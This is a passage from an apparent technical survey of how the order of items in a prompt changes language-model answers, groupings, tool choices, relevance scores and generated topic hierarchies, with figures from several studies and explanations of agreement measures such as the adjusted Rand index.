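| Images (MedFrameQA) | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 3% | 10% | 7 points |
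| Images (MedFrameQA) | Gemini-Flash 3 | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Passages (MedXpertQA) | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11% | 20% | 9 points |
| Passages (MedXpertQA) | Gemini-Flash 3 | 15% | 21% | 6 points |

Even at temperature 0, ordinary variation accounted for more than half of the flips in three of these four cases. The services for the Claude and ChatGPT models did not accept a temperature of 0, so their flip rates include an unknown share of random variation. In a separate check, three identical calls disagreed in 6% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% for ChatGPT 5.5. Taking the majority vote over repeated calls changed each commercial model's flip rate by at most 4 points, which suggests that noise does not dominate the results. The evidence for an order effect is good for the Gemini models, but the exact flip rates of the other models are less certain.

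Order had little or no effect in some settings and a large effect in others. When a request clearly called for one particular tool, shuffling the tool descriptions changed none of the 200 choices by the two Gemini models. On a harder set of requests, it changed 52% and 55% of their choices. Shuffling worked examples changed at most 0.5% of answers to school mathematics problems, but 32–54% of answers to programming problems.

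The models' own confidence was a poor guide to their order sensitivity. Seven of them rated their confidence on medical questions from 0 to 1, and the team compared each model's flip rate with its reported doubt (1 minus its confidence). The flip rate exceeded reported doubt for all seven, by 9 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 62 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini.

Paruchuri and colleagues also tested whether prompt changes could reduce flips, mostly on the two Gemini models. The most promising change was to have the model rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering. This lowered Gemini-Pro's flip rate on the medical passages from 30% to 18%, but Gemini-Flash's rose from 26% to 30%. On mathematics problems with pictures, the rates stayed at 29% and 35%. A further round of prompting to reconcile several answers undid the gain, with rates of 29% for Pro and 40% for Flash. A short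 note in the prompt about order raised flips by 2 points on average across five models. Raising the reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens cut Gemini-Pro's flips on the hard medical questions from 41% to 28%, but made no difference on the easier MMLU-Pro. These tests used 50 or 100 questions each. The audit gives a margin of error of 12 to 15 points for 50 questions, so changes of a few points mean little.

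Repeated calls did a little better. Answering only when two calls agreed covered 80% of the questions and raised accuracy on those from 62.9% to 64.8%. A majority vote over three calls reached the same 64.8% on all the questions, and a vote over six reached 64.0%.

The audit's tests ran in May 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. GPT-6.1 Sol's 3.6% in the test by Ok and colleagues is lower than any figure in the Facet-Probe table, but that test used four orders instead of six, had easier questions and covered only answer options. GPT-6 Luna's 34.2% suggests that newer models are not always more stable.

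### Groupings

When a model sorts items into groups, there may be no correct grouping to check against, so a tester compares the groupings from two orders. *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023), which has one model write a list of topics and another assign documents to them, uses three measures of agreement.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs of items. Suppose a model groups four items as ab|cd, and after a reordering as ac|bd. There are six pairs. The two groupings agree about ad and bc, which are apart both times, and disagree about the other four. The plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which they agree, 2/6. But two unrelated groupings also agree on some pairs by luck, so the ARI corrects for chance:

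ARI = (S − E) / (M − E), with E = PQ/T and M = (P + Q)/2

P is the number of pairs that share a group in the first grouping, Q is the number that do in the second, S is the number that do in both, and T is the total number of pairs. In the example, P = Q = 2, S = 0 and T = 6, so E = 2/3 and M = 2. The ARI is (0 − 2/3) / (2 − 2/3) = −0.5, so the groupings agree less than expected by chance.

Best-match purity pairs each group C in one grouping with the group D in the other that overlaps it most. The score for a pair is 2 × (items in both) / (items in C + items in D), and the measure is the average of the best scores, weighted by the size of C. Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. A common version is

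NMI = 2 I(U, V) / (H(U) + H(V))

where H(U) is the uncertainty about which group of grouping U a random item belongs to, and I(U, V) is the amount by which knowing its group in V reduces that uncertainty.

| First grouping | Second grouping | Number of groups | Best-match purity | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab\|cd | ab\|cd | 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ab\|cd | ac\|bd | 2 and 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
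| ab\|cd | a\|b\|c\|d | 2 and 4 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| ab\|cd | abcd | 2 and 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

Putting every item in its own group is useless, but it scores fairly well on purity and NMI because neither measure corrects for chance. The ARI does correct for chance, but it counts pairs of items, so large groups dominate it and changes among small groups barely affect it. A group of 100 items contains 4,950 pairs, while a group of 10 contains only 45.

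The number of categories is also worth reporting because it is easy to understand and can change a great deal. Reshuffling the documents, for example, took *TopicGPT* from 79 topics to 118. None of these measures compares the categories' names or definitions. For that, a tester can have people match the two lists by meaning. Pham and colleagues had three annotators match topics against a reference list and mark those that were too broad or narrow, missing, or repeated. A tester can also sort the same items into each list's categories and compute the ARI, although the sorting adds some variation of its own.

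### Hierarchies

For a hierarchy, the simplest method is to compute the ARI separately at each level. Suppose a model files interview passages a and b under Money > Rent, c under Money > Wages, and d under Health. After a reordering, it files a under Money > Rent, b and c under Money > Debts, and d under Health. At the top level, both versions group the passages as abc|d, so the ARI is 1. One level down, the groupings are ab|c|d and a|bc|d, and the ARI is −0.2. The reordering changed the model's subcategories but not its main themes.

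A tester can score how well two trees agree by taking every set of three items and checking which two are closest in each tree, meaning that they share a more specific category with each other than with the third. In the example, the closest pair among a, b and c is a and b in the first version but b and c in the second. The other three sets (abd, acd and bcd) give the same result in both, so the trees agree on 3 of 4 sets. This method also works when the trees have different depths. Unrelated trees agree on about a third of the sets if each set has a closest pair. A thousand items make about 166 million sets of three, so for large collections the tester has to draw a sample.

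Groupings and hierarchies need a same-order control as much as single answers do. Here a higher score means more agreement, so the subtraction runs the other way:

order effect = average agreement (same order) − average agreement (different orders)

With five runs on one order and five runs on five different orders, each average covers ten pairs of outputs.

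## What happens when a model picks or scores items from a list

### Is this word in the set?

Hergert and colleagues asked a model whether sets such as {cherry, pear, melon, banana} contained a given word, listing the members in every possible order. The word was either a member of the set, a member that the team had just removed, or a word from another set. A third of the prompts were in plain English. The rest were short Python programs, and the model had to work out whether a test such as "is North in S" was true or false.

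The seven models, all now old, answered 98.6% of the questions correctly on average. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest, scored 94.7%, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 99.9%. Reordering the set changed the answer to a few percent of the questions, well above the error rate. For example, if one question in 20 were answered wrongly in one of 24 orders, 5% of the questions would be inconsistent but only 0.2% of the answers would be wrong.

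Some of the inconsistency also appeared in the Python prompts, although Python sets have no order. Larger models were not always more consistent. When the sets contained numbers, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B were surprisingly sensitive to order in the simpler Python prompts, while the 8B Llama model was not. The team used greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot explain the changes.

### Choosing one option

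Early work on choosing from lists used multiple-choice exams. In 2023 and 2024, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, and separately Zheng and colleagues, found that models favored certain choices and that reordering the options could change accuracy substantially, according to *The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025). The best models are now nearly stable on easy four-option questions, and researchers have turned to harder questions, longer lists and models built only to choose.

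Guan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which came between those two periods. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, before and after shuffling. F1 did not change when GPT-4o mini judged whether two sentences meant the same thing, but it fell from 0.55 to 0.48 when the same model, with worked examples in the prompt, picked the better of two long answers. Shuffling lowered F1 more for longer inputs in nearly all of the experiments. As with the political codebook, many answers can change even when the net change is small.

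In November 2026, Liu and colleagues ran a broader test on ten decision models. Eight are open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, and two are commercial services, Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API. Companies use such models to route documents, handle support requests or pick an agent's next tool, and software usually acts on the decision without human review.

On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy in the worst case. Mammoth 27B lost the least, falling from an average of 77.3% to 66.9% in the worst case. Jev fell from 81.3% to 69.8%, and the OpenAI service from 56.2% to 35.1%. The gap between average and worst-case accuracy was 13.3 points for d3-nano, only 2.9 points more than for Mammoth, which has twelve times as many parameters.

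The team then varied the length of the list, using 200 requests from CLINC150, a dataset in which the model has to identify what a user of a digital assistant wants. The full list has 151 options, including one for requests that fit none of the others. Each shorter list contained the correct option and was part of every longer one. The table gives the gap between average and worst-case accuracy, in percentage points.

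| Options listed | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 151 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammoth 27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Jev | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Kev 4B | 2.9 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 26.0 | 32.8 | 37.8 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 19.1 | 38.2 | 47.8 |

With all 151 options, the OpenAI service averaged 85.6% accuracy but got only 37.8% of the questions right under every order, a loss of 55.8% of its average accuracy. With 4 options, the loss was 2.2%. The most extreme case came from a similar dataset, MASSIVE, where Intern-Decision 4B kept 96.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options and 7.5% with 60.

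### Why longer lists do worse

Part of the increase comes from the way the team measured it. They tested a question with K options in K orders, using a Latin square, and the model had to answer correctly in every order. If a model has a 2% chance of error under each order, and the errors are independent, it gets all 4 orders right 92% of the time with 4 options, but all 151 right only 5% of the time with 151. The orders also cover every combination of option and position, 16 with 4 options and 22,801 with 151, and the model fails the question if even one combination misleads it.

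It is hard to say how much of the increase this explains. When Liu and colleagues tested Kev 4B on 100 MMLU-Pro questions, its worst-case accuracy fell only from 32% over 10 orders to 30% over 50. But those questions were hard, and the first 10 orders may have already exposed most of the questions that the model would fail in some order. Testing more orders could matter more on easier questions that the model fails in only a few orders.

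The other part is probably a real weakness. A list of 151 user requests is much more likely than a list of 4 to contain near-duplicates. Adding options can't lower the highest score among the wrong ones, so the correct option's lead tends to shrink, and a smaller effect from its position or neighbors can change the answer. Mammoth 27B was tested on the same 151 orders as the others and lost only 2.6 points, so a long list doesn't always cause a large loss.

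Users who shuffle a list once would see much less change than the worst-case figures. The pairwise flip rate, which is how often the answer changes between two orders, does not rise with the number of orders tested. On the 151 options, it was 13.5% for the OpenAI service, 5.4% for Jev and 1.1% for Mammoth. The OpenAI service's rate was 37.9% on MMLU-Pro, which has at most ten options per question, so the difficulty of the questions can matter more than the length of the list.

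### Judging 2,000 items together

In the examples so far, the model looks for one item and can ignore the rest. In the task that Chen and colleagues set, which of two labels is more common among up to 2,000 items, every item counts. Besides sentiment, they used four other kinds of item:

- mathematics problems with an odd or an even answer
- texts that name a person or a place
- posts that use the word "the" once or more than once
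- sentences in which "java" is an island or a programming language

The experiments used only items that two models had classified correctly one at a time. These made up more than 90% of the items in every task. A program that labeled each of the 2,000 items with 90% accuracy and then counted the labels would report the wrong majority about once in a billion tries.

With 1,100 items of the majority label and 900 of the other, the seven arrangements were:

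| Arrangement | Where the majority items go |
|---|---|
| Random | anywhere |
| Majority first | before all the others |
| Majority last | after all the others |
| Majority at the edges | 550 at the start and 550 at the end |
| Majority in the middle | between two blocks of 450 others |
| Soft edges | the labels alternate, with the 200 surplus items split between start and end |
| Soft middle | the labels alternate, with the 200 surplus items in the middle |

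Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall accuracy, 81.7%, and the smallest well-supported gap between its best and worst arrangements, 40 points. More than half of the models did worst when the majority was in the middle. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 rarely gave a valid answer within the 20,000-token limit, so their results mean little.

Each arrangement's figure comes from about 30 runs per model. With that few runs, chance alone would put the best of seven arrangements roughly 20 points above the worst. The measured gaps are at least twice that, and most are in the same direction, so the effect is systematic. Putting the majority first still gave an advantage with 100 items. The gaps tended to grow as the sets got larger and the two labels became more evenly balanced.

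Many of the models apparently did not go through the whole list. The team read the written reasoning behind 222 wrong answers. In 72% of them, the reasoning mainly covered consecutive items from the beginning, typically stopping within the first 200. In one case, gpt-oss-120b went through 550 personal names, found a place at item 551 and guessed that the remaining 1,450 items were places too, but the last 550 were names. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found that the first 500 items alternated between the two labels, checked the last 100 and answered that the labels were tied, missing the surplus of one label in the middle.

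Counts from four reasoning models are consistent with this. In 671 of 822 valid runs, the written reasoning mentioned fewer than a quarter of the item numbers. It mentioned all of them in 30 runs, and 29 of those ended in the right answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, and a model can process items without naming them.

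Chen and colleagues also tried three changes to the prompt, on three models. A hint that the answer had to rest on all the items, not a sample, made little difference. Advice to work in batches and add up the counts helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the most, but unevenly across arrangements. Instructions that the models wrote themselves before seeing the items lowered accuracy for all three, and Qwen3.6-35B did worst with them. All 270 of the instructions it wrote asked for only the final answer and ruled out intermediate work. Gaps of 43 to 74 points between the best and worst arrangements remained under every prompt.

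Allowing more tokens for reasoning did not solve the problem either. Raising Qwen3.6-35B's limit from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens cut the share of runs without a valid answer from 33.7% to 1.1%. Its valid answers were still about 75% accurate, and the gap narrowed from 62 to 50 points.

### Choosing among interchangeable tools

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling other software, such as a weather service or a payment system. Often several services could do the same job, and the agent has to pick one from a list. *BiasBusters* (2025) defines tool-selection bias as systematically favoring some services for reasons unrelated to their usefulness for the task. It groups services that can all handle a given request and measures how far a model's choices among them are from an even split.

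Bias is measured as the total variation distance between the model's choices and an even split. With five equivalent services, an even split gives each 20% of the requests. A model that always picks the first service listed will choose each service equally often across all orders, so its bias toward particular services is 0. Its position bias is ½ × (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.8, the highest value possible with five services. A model that always picks the same company's service has a service bias of 0.8 and a position bias of 0.

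Randomizing the list for each request spreads the first model's choices evenly but doesn't fix the second model's bias, which needs a deeper intervention according to *BiasBusters*. A flip rate would detect only the first model's bias, because the second model's choices don't change with the order. All five services would work, so neither model makes a mistake in the usual sense. The harm is to companies that get less business because of where a program listed them, and to anyone who needs the agent to behave consistently.

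How much the order of tools matters also depends on how clearly the request points to one of them, as the Facet-Probe audit found.

### Scoring documents

Search software often has a language model score documents for relevance, several to a prompt, and passes the scores to another program. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) studies three uses of such scores. The program may keep every document that scores above a threshold, or give the highest-scoring few to a second model that answers a question from them. In the third use, the scored items are a model's responses, and the scores determine which response is the good example and which is the bad one when developers train another model.

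Developers usually compare scorers by ranking quality, often with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten. The team trained five scorers whose nDCG@10 differed by no more than 0.010, so a developer would have little reason to prefer one. They then shuffled the same documents and compared the sets that passed the threshold. The overlap between sets, where 1 means identical, ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 depending on the scorer.

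Ranking quality doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the order of the top ten, while a threshold depends on the scores themselves. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and the document in tenth place scores 0.52. If a reshuffle lowers every score by 0.04, the ranking stays the same, but that document falls to 0.48 and no longer passes the threshold.

The scorers in this test read 100 passages in five prompts of 20, so shuffling all 100 changed which passages appeared together as well as their order. The result is the same for a user, but the figures of 0.66 to 0.84 may overstate the effect of order alone within one prompt.

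The effects carried over to the next step. With four scorers trained to resist order effects, the model answering questions from the top documents still gave different answers for 12.5% to 16.4% of pairs of orders. Without such training, the choice of the best response was right under some of ten random orders and wrong under others for 65.4% of queries. If developers used those choices as training data, the order of the responses would partly determine what the next model learned.

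### Where the effect is small or overstated

Strong models are close to order-invariant when there are few options and the questions are easy, as GPT-6.1 Sol was in the test by Ok and colleagues. On ARC, a set of school science questions with four options, Jev averaged 97.8% and got 97.4% right under every tested order. Its pairwise flip rate was 0.6%. Mammoth 27B showed no gap on CLINC150 until the list passed 50 options. But order can matter even with four options. On MMLU, which is harder than ARC, the OpenAI Decisions API averaged 85.4% but scored 77.7% in the worst case.

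Raw usage data can also make order look more important than it is, because the best items often come first. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.4 answer 129 everyday questions by searching the web, with five results per search. The agent cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. But search engines rank more relevant pages higher, so the agent might have cited the top pages wherever they appeared.

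To separate the two explanations, the researchers chose 113 pairs of documents, each pair from the same search and supporting the same fact. They chose the pairs without knowing where the documents had ranked or whether the agent had cited them. They then replayed the agent's conversation with only the two documents swapped, and had the model regenerate only its final answer. A document was 7.9 points more likely to be cited in the higher position. In a second test, on pairs they had set aside, the difference was 0.

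The 42.3-point figure compares first place with fifth across all documents, while the 7.9-point figure comes from swapping two documents that both contained the answer and may have been only one place apart. The 7.9 points are therefore not simply the part of the 42.3 that position causes, and Selvam and Ghosh warn against subtracting one from the other. Their answers were also noisy, since 15% of the decisions on whether to cite a document changed when the model answered again from an identical conversation. Even so, the swaps give little support to the idea that moving a page up the list would by itself get it many more citations.

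Position can matter more in simpler prompts. Selvam and Ghosh describe an experiment by Vishwakarma and colleagues (2026) with artificial prompts that contained two competing sources. Across six models, position and relevance most influenced which source the answer cited first, a narrower outcome than whether a source is cited at all. Real searches return more documents, and the agent often cites several, so a source that isn't cited first can still appear in the answer.

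## What happens when a model builds groups, lists and hierarchies

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, a list of topics, a grouping or a hierarchy can change after a reordering without either version being wrong.

The order of the input items in these tasks is often a by-product of earlier software. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for judging how new a research paper is, gives a model the titles and abstracts of 50 related papers and has it write a hierarchy of three to five levels in one call. The software then removes duplicate entries and has the model place any missing papers, but these checks cannot show whether the same 50 papers in another order would have produced different branches. In *Using Zero-shot Prompting in the Automatic Creation and Expansion of Topic Taxonomies* (2024), software merges several lists of words about bank transactions, removes repeats and gives the remaining words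 to a model, in whatever order the merge left them, to arrange in a hierarchy.

### Several hierarchies can be good

*In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (Wang, Ren and Wilson, 2025) gives the example of animal pictures, which can be sorted by color or by species. A prompt can name the criterion, but many don't. The prompt in *OpenNovelty* tells the model to choose whichever criterion best separates the papers. If two criteria are about equally good, a small effect of order could determine which one the model chooses, and that would change every category below the top level.

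*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) compares two ways of turning lists of nouns into hierarchies. One method produced more categories and more levels, but the categories were of similar quality. People don't always agree on quality. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) had two people rate the same software-engineering category systems on up to 12 criteria. Their agreement ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 depending on the dataset, where 1 is perfect agreement.

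A single item can also fit in several places. Pham and colleagues examined five documents that TopicGPT and human labelers had put under different topics, and concluded that each could reasonably have several topics. One fit both "Labor" and "Transportation Safety". When they let the model assign more than one topic, it gave three of the five both its own label and the human one.

A test of the groups, lists or hierarchies a model builds has to measure both how good each structure is and how closely structures built from different input orders agree. These measures can give very different results. Suppose people sort eight documents into two topics. Given the documents in one order, a model splits the first topic in half, and given another order, it splits the second. Each of the model's groupings is then closer to the human grouping than to the other.

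| Who made the grouping | Grouping | ARI with the human grouping |
|---|---|---|
| People | abcd\|efgh | 1 |
| Model, first order | ab\|cd\|efgh | 0.70 |
| Model, second order | abcd\|ef\|gh | 0.70 |

The model's two groupings are equally close to the human one, but the ARI between them is only 0.30. A tester who only compares each grouping with the human labels would miss this difference.

### TopicGPT's shuffled documents

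The stability test of TopicGPT had a similar outcome. Pham and colleagues ran it in 2023 with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, so the exact figures are out of date, but it included both a shuffled run and an identical rerun, which is still unusual.

The documents were summaries of bills from the US Congress. The team drew 1,000 at random and gave them to GPT-4 one at a time, along with the list of topics so far, which started with two examples. For each bill, GPT-4 either used a topic on the list or added a new one. GPT-3.5-turbo then assigned one topic to each of 15,242 other bills. Both models ran at temperature 0.

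The order of the bills matters because each decision depends on the topics already on the list. If the broad topic "Transportation" is already there when the model reads a bill about school buses, the model can file the bill under it. If the school bus bill comes first, the model may write a narrow topic that few later bills fit. *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025) describes a similar procedure for groups of election advertisements, which the model reads in the order of their arbitrary ID numbers.

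The team reran the procedure, changing one thing each time. The table gives the number of topics and how closely the assignments agree with those of the default run and with the human labels.

| What changed | Topics | ARI with the default run | Purity against human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default run | 79 | – | 0.57 |
| Nothing (identical rerun) | 79 | 0.92 | – |
| Same documents, shuffled | 118 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
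| Different documents | 73 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Three more example topics | 123 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Prompt written for Wikipedia articles | 147 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Pham and colleagues call the method stable, with good reason. Shuffling barely changed agreement with the human labels. Purity fell from 0.57 to 0.55, ARI fell from 0.42 to 0.40, and NMI stayed at 0.52. They also ran latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic model that predates language models, ten times on the same bills. The ARI between two LDA runs was 0.55 on average, so a shuffled TopicGPT run agreed with the default run more than LDA runs agreed with each other. The shuffle did little harm for someone who wants assignments about as good as before.

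Someone who uses the topic list itself might disagree, because the same 1,000 documents produced 39 more topics after a shuffle, an increase of 49%. A political scientist who reports which topics Congress deals with, or counts the bills under each, would publish a noticeably different list. The ARI was 0.63 after the shuffle and 0.92 for the identical rerun, so the order effect on it is about 0.29. Shuffling the documents changed the assignments about as much as drawing a different sample of documents (0.61), and it changed the number of topics much more.

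The test used one shuffle and one rerun, so it doesn't measure how much either figure would vary. The default run finished in August 2023 and the modified runs in October, and an update to the hosted models in between could have contributed to the difference. The comparison also used unrefined lists. TopicGPT has an optional refinement step that merges near-duplicate topics and drops rare ones, and it cut the default list from 79 topics to 24 without lowering purity. Three annotators judged on average that 70% of the 79 topics were too broad, too narrow, missing or repeated, against 32% after refinement. Many of the extra topics in the shuffled run may have been narrow ones that refinement would have removed, which would make the two final lists closer in length than 79 and 118.

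### Grouping items inside one prompt

A model can also receive all the items in one prompt and return a group number for each. Wang and colleagues tested this with numbers instead of text so they would know the correct grouping. They picked random center points, scattered 10 to 50 data points around them, and asked the model to list each point's group number. In the test of input order, each problem had two groups, and each point had three coordinates. A setting called the degrees of freedom controlled how many extreme outliers the data had, with many at 1 and almost none at 100.

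For each problem, the team put the points in five different orders. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the average standard deviation of accuracy over the five orders, in percentage points. The last two rows are for versions of Llama 3.1 8B that the team trained on about 100,000 such problems. The second was also trained on permuted copies of those problems.

| Method | Degrees of freedom 1 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
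|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 75% (4) | 95% (3) | 99% (0) | 99% (0) |
| GPT-4o | 83% (8) | 95% (3) | 97% (2) | 98% (1) |
| Trained Llama | 92% (4) | 97% (2) | 98% (1) | 99% (1) |
| Trained Llama, permuted copies | 93% (3) | 98% (1) | 98% (1) | 99% (0) |

GPT-4o's accuracy varied by 8 points on the data with the most outliers and by 1 point on the data with the fewest. As in the multiple-choice tests, more accurate methods tended to vary less. Training on permuted copies reduced the deviation by at most one point, and the figures are rounded to whole points.

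Part of the variation probably has nothing to do with order. K-means, a standard clustering program that uses only the distances between data points, varied by 4 points on the hardest data. It normally starts from randomly chosen centers, so its results can differ even when the order stays the same. GPT-4o's 8-point variation may also include ordinary differences between calls, because the test did not rerun the same order to measure them.

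The model may misplace different points under different orders without any change in accuracy. Comparing the five groupings with each other would have measured order sensitivity more directly.

### What better orders do

*ClusterFusion* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether some orders of the texts lead to better groupings than others. GPT-4o first reads the texts in one prompt and writes topics with definitions, then assigns each text to a topic in a separate call. Unlike TopicGPT, the method specifies the number of topics, so the order can change the topics but should not change their number.

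The team used five datasets, from 406 YouTube comments on a demonstration of OpenAI's Codex to 6,410 reviews of Adobe's Lightroom app. For the reviews, the model read a sample of 1,000 in the first step, and for the other datasets it read everything. Each dataset came with topics that people had assigned. The team compared four orders:

- random order
- sorted by group, after k-means had formed preliminary groups from numerical representations of the texts
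- sorted by similarity to the first text
- ideal order, with all texts on the same human-assigned topic next to each other

The ideal order requires knowing the answer, so it is impossible in practice, but it gives an upper limit. In a final condition, the team skipped the first step and gave the model the correct topics. Accuracy is the share of texts in the right group after the model's groups are matched as closely as possible to the human topics. Each figure is the average of five runs.

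| Order of the texts | Bank queries | Assistant requests | Tweets | Codex comments | Lightroom reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.7% | 77.6% | 71.6% | 61.8% | 81.9% |
| By k-means group | 66.3% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 63.6% | 82.8% |
| By similarity | 68.3% | 87.3% | 87.1% | 66.0% | 83.5% |
| Ideal | 79.4% | 90.3% | 91.3% | 69.9% | 84.2% |
| Correct topics supplied | 88.8% | 91.0% | 92.1% | 80.0% | 92.3% |

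Sorting by similarity beat random order on every dataset. The tweets had the largest gain, 15.5 points, which the study reports as a relative increase of 22%. They also had the most variable results, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points over the five runs in similarity order. The gains on the bank queries and the assistant requests were large compared with the spread between runs, but those on the Codex comments (4.2 points) and the Lightroom reviews (1.6 points) were not, and could be partly due to chance. The size of the gain also depends on the measure, since sorting the bank queries by similarity raised accuracy by 5.6 points but NMI by only 0.6.

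The order of the texts affected the first step, writing the topics, much more than the second, assigning texts to them. When the model received the correct topics, it assigned 80% to 92% of the texts correctly, with no measurable variation between runs. Most of the errors in the other conditions therefore came from the topics the model had written. The names it gave those topics were about equally close to the human names in every order. On the Codex comments, the name-similarity score was 0.49 with random order and 0.52 with similarity order.

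The effect persisted with a newer model. The team repeated the test on the Codex comments with GPT-5 and Qwen3, an open model.

| Order of the Codex comments | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.8% | 64.9% | 51.6% |
| By k-means group | 63.6% | 65.3% | 55.1% |
| By similarity | 66.0% | 69.0% | 56.0% |
| Ideal | 69.9% | 80.0% | 61.4% |
| Correct topics supplied | 80.0% | 80.5% | 78.1% |

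GPT-5 did almost as well with the comments in ideal order as it did with the correct topics in the prompt. The ideal order raised GPT-5's score by 15.1 points and GPT-4o's by 8.1. With random order, GPT-5 was only about 3 points ahead of GPT-4o.

Sorting a list adds information, so these gains do not measure order sensitivity alone. The ideal order puts texts on the same human-assigned topic together, so a model can recover much of the grouping by noticing where the subject changes. Sorting by k-means group similarly gives the model information from another algorithm's clustering. However, the prompt did not mention the sorting, and a perfect model could have worked out the similarities from the texts alone. The test shows that GPT-4o did not fully do so when similar texts were far apart.

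The test also doesn't show how much the topics differ between one random order and another. Accuracy under random order varied by 1 to 3 points between runs, which suggests the model wrote topics of about the same quality each time. As with TopicGPT, the topics could still have been quite different.

Other information in the prompt mattered more than order. On the Codex comments, adding background on the product and its competitors, along with a preference about which comments to group together, raised accuracy from 53.8% to 66.0%. This 12.2-point gain is about three times the gain from sorting by similarity.

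### Records that describe the same thing

Some groupings have a right answer. Entity resolution, for example, means finding database records that refer to the same real thing, such as two listings of one camera under slightly different names. Two listings either describe the same camera or they do not, so if the grouping changes with the order of the records, at least one version is wrong.

Fu, Mehrotra and colleagues (2025), in *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models*, gave a model small sets of records and asked it to group those that matched. Using up to 200 sets per configuration, they found that the model grouped records better when those for each entity were listed together than when the order was random. They show this result only in a chart, so the exact size of the gain is unclear. Their test order, like the ideal order in *ClusterFusion*, was also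 based on the correct grouping. Results got worse once a set held more than nine or ten records.

In practice nobody knows beforehand which records belong together, so the team's full system estimates the groups. The system places similar records next to each other, has GPT-4o mini group them, and checks the result. For each record, it finds the least similar record in the same group and the most similar record in any other group. If the record is more similar to the one in the other group, the system treats it as misplaced, moves it next to the group it resembles and asks the model again.

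| Records | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific citations (Cora) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Products (Alaska) | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Geographic names (AS) | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The check raised the number of model calls by about a tenth. These gains come from both detecting errors and changing the order, so they don't measure the effect of order alone. But the model ran at temperature 0, so resending the same list would mostly return the same grouping. Moving the suspect record can let the model correct it.

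### How much taxonomies vary without any reordering

A taxonomy is a system of categories, often with several levels. Nakashima and colleagues measured how much the taxonomies generated by two methods vary between identical runs. In TnT-LLM, a model summarizes each item, then writes, updates and reviews the categories over several batches of items. In CLIMB, a clustering program groups the items, then a model names the groups and builds the higher levels.

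The team ran each method five times with each of five models on the smallest of their eight datasets, which contains 81 reports of a type of software fault. Researchers had sorted these reports into six categories on a single level. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest results over the five runs. Coverage is the share of the researchers' categories that the generated list approximately includes. The study gives each taxonomy's size as a ratio, which is converted here to a number of categories.

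| Model | Coverage, TnT-LLM | Coverage, CLIMB | Number of categories, TnT-LLM | Number of categories, CLIMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.08 | 0.11 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.08 | 0.03 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |

With TnT-LLM, the number of categories varied by one or two between runs, even though the prompt specified how many to write. CLIMB was steadier, which Nakashima and colleagues attribute to its clustering program and fewer model calls. Scores for structural similarity to the researchers' taxonomy varied by 5 to 22 points with TnT-LLM and by 2 to 10 points with CLIMB. For the dataset, TnT-LLM scored 52 on average and CLIMB scored 59.

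The team reran the methods without shuffling the reports, so their figures can't show whether shuffling would have changed the taxonomies more than rerunning did. The figures do provide a baseline. Compared with it, a change of two in the number of TnT-LLM's categories after a shuffle would be weak evidence of an order effect. The dataset was small and its taxonomy had only one level, so larger taxonomies may well vary more.

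Runs can largely agree on themes even when their lists are not identical. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) describes a tool in which a model compares the written reasoning of two other models and lists the features that distinguish them. Five runs with different random seeds produced 93 features, about 19 per run. The researchers grouped these by meaning into 17 clusters, most of which contained features from at least four runs. This test also compared reruns, and it compared only the names and definitions of the features, so the runs could still have sorted the same reasoning texts differently.

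### Topic models before language models

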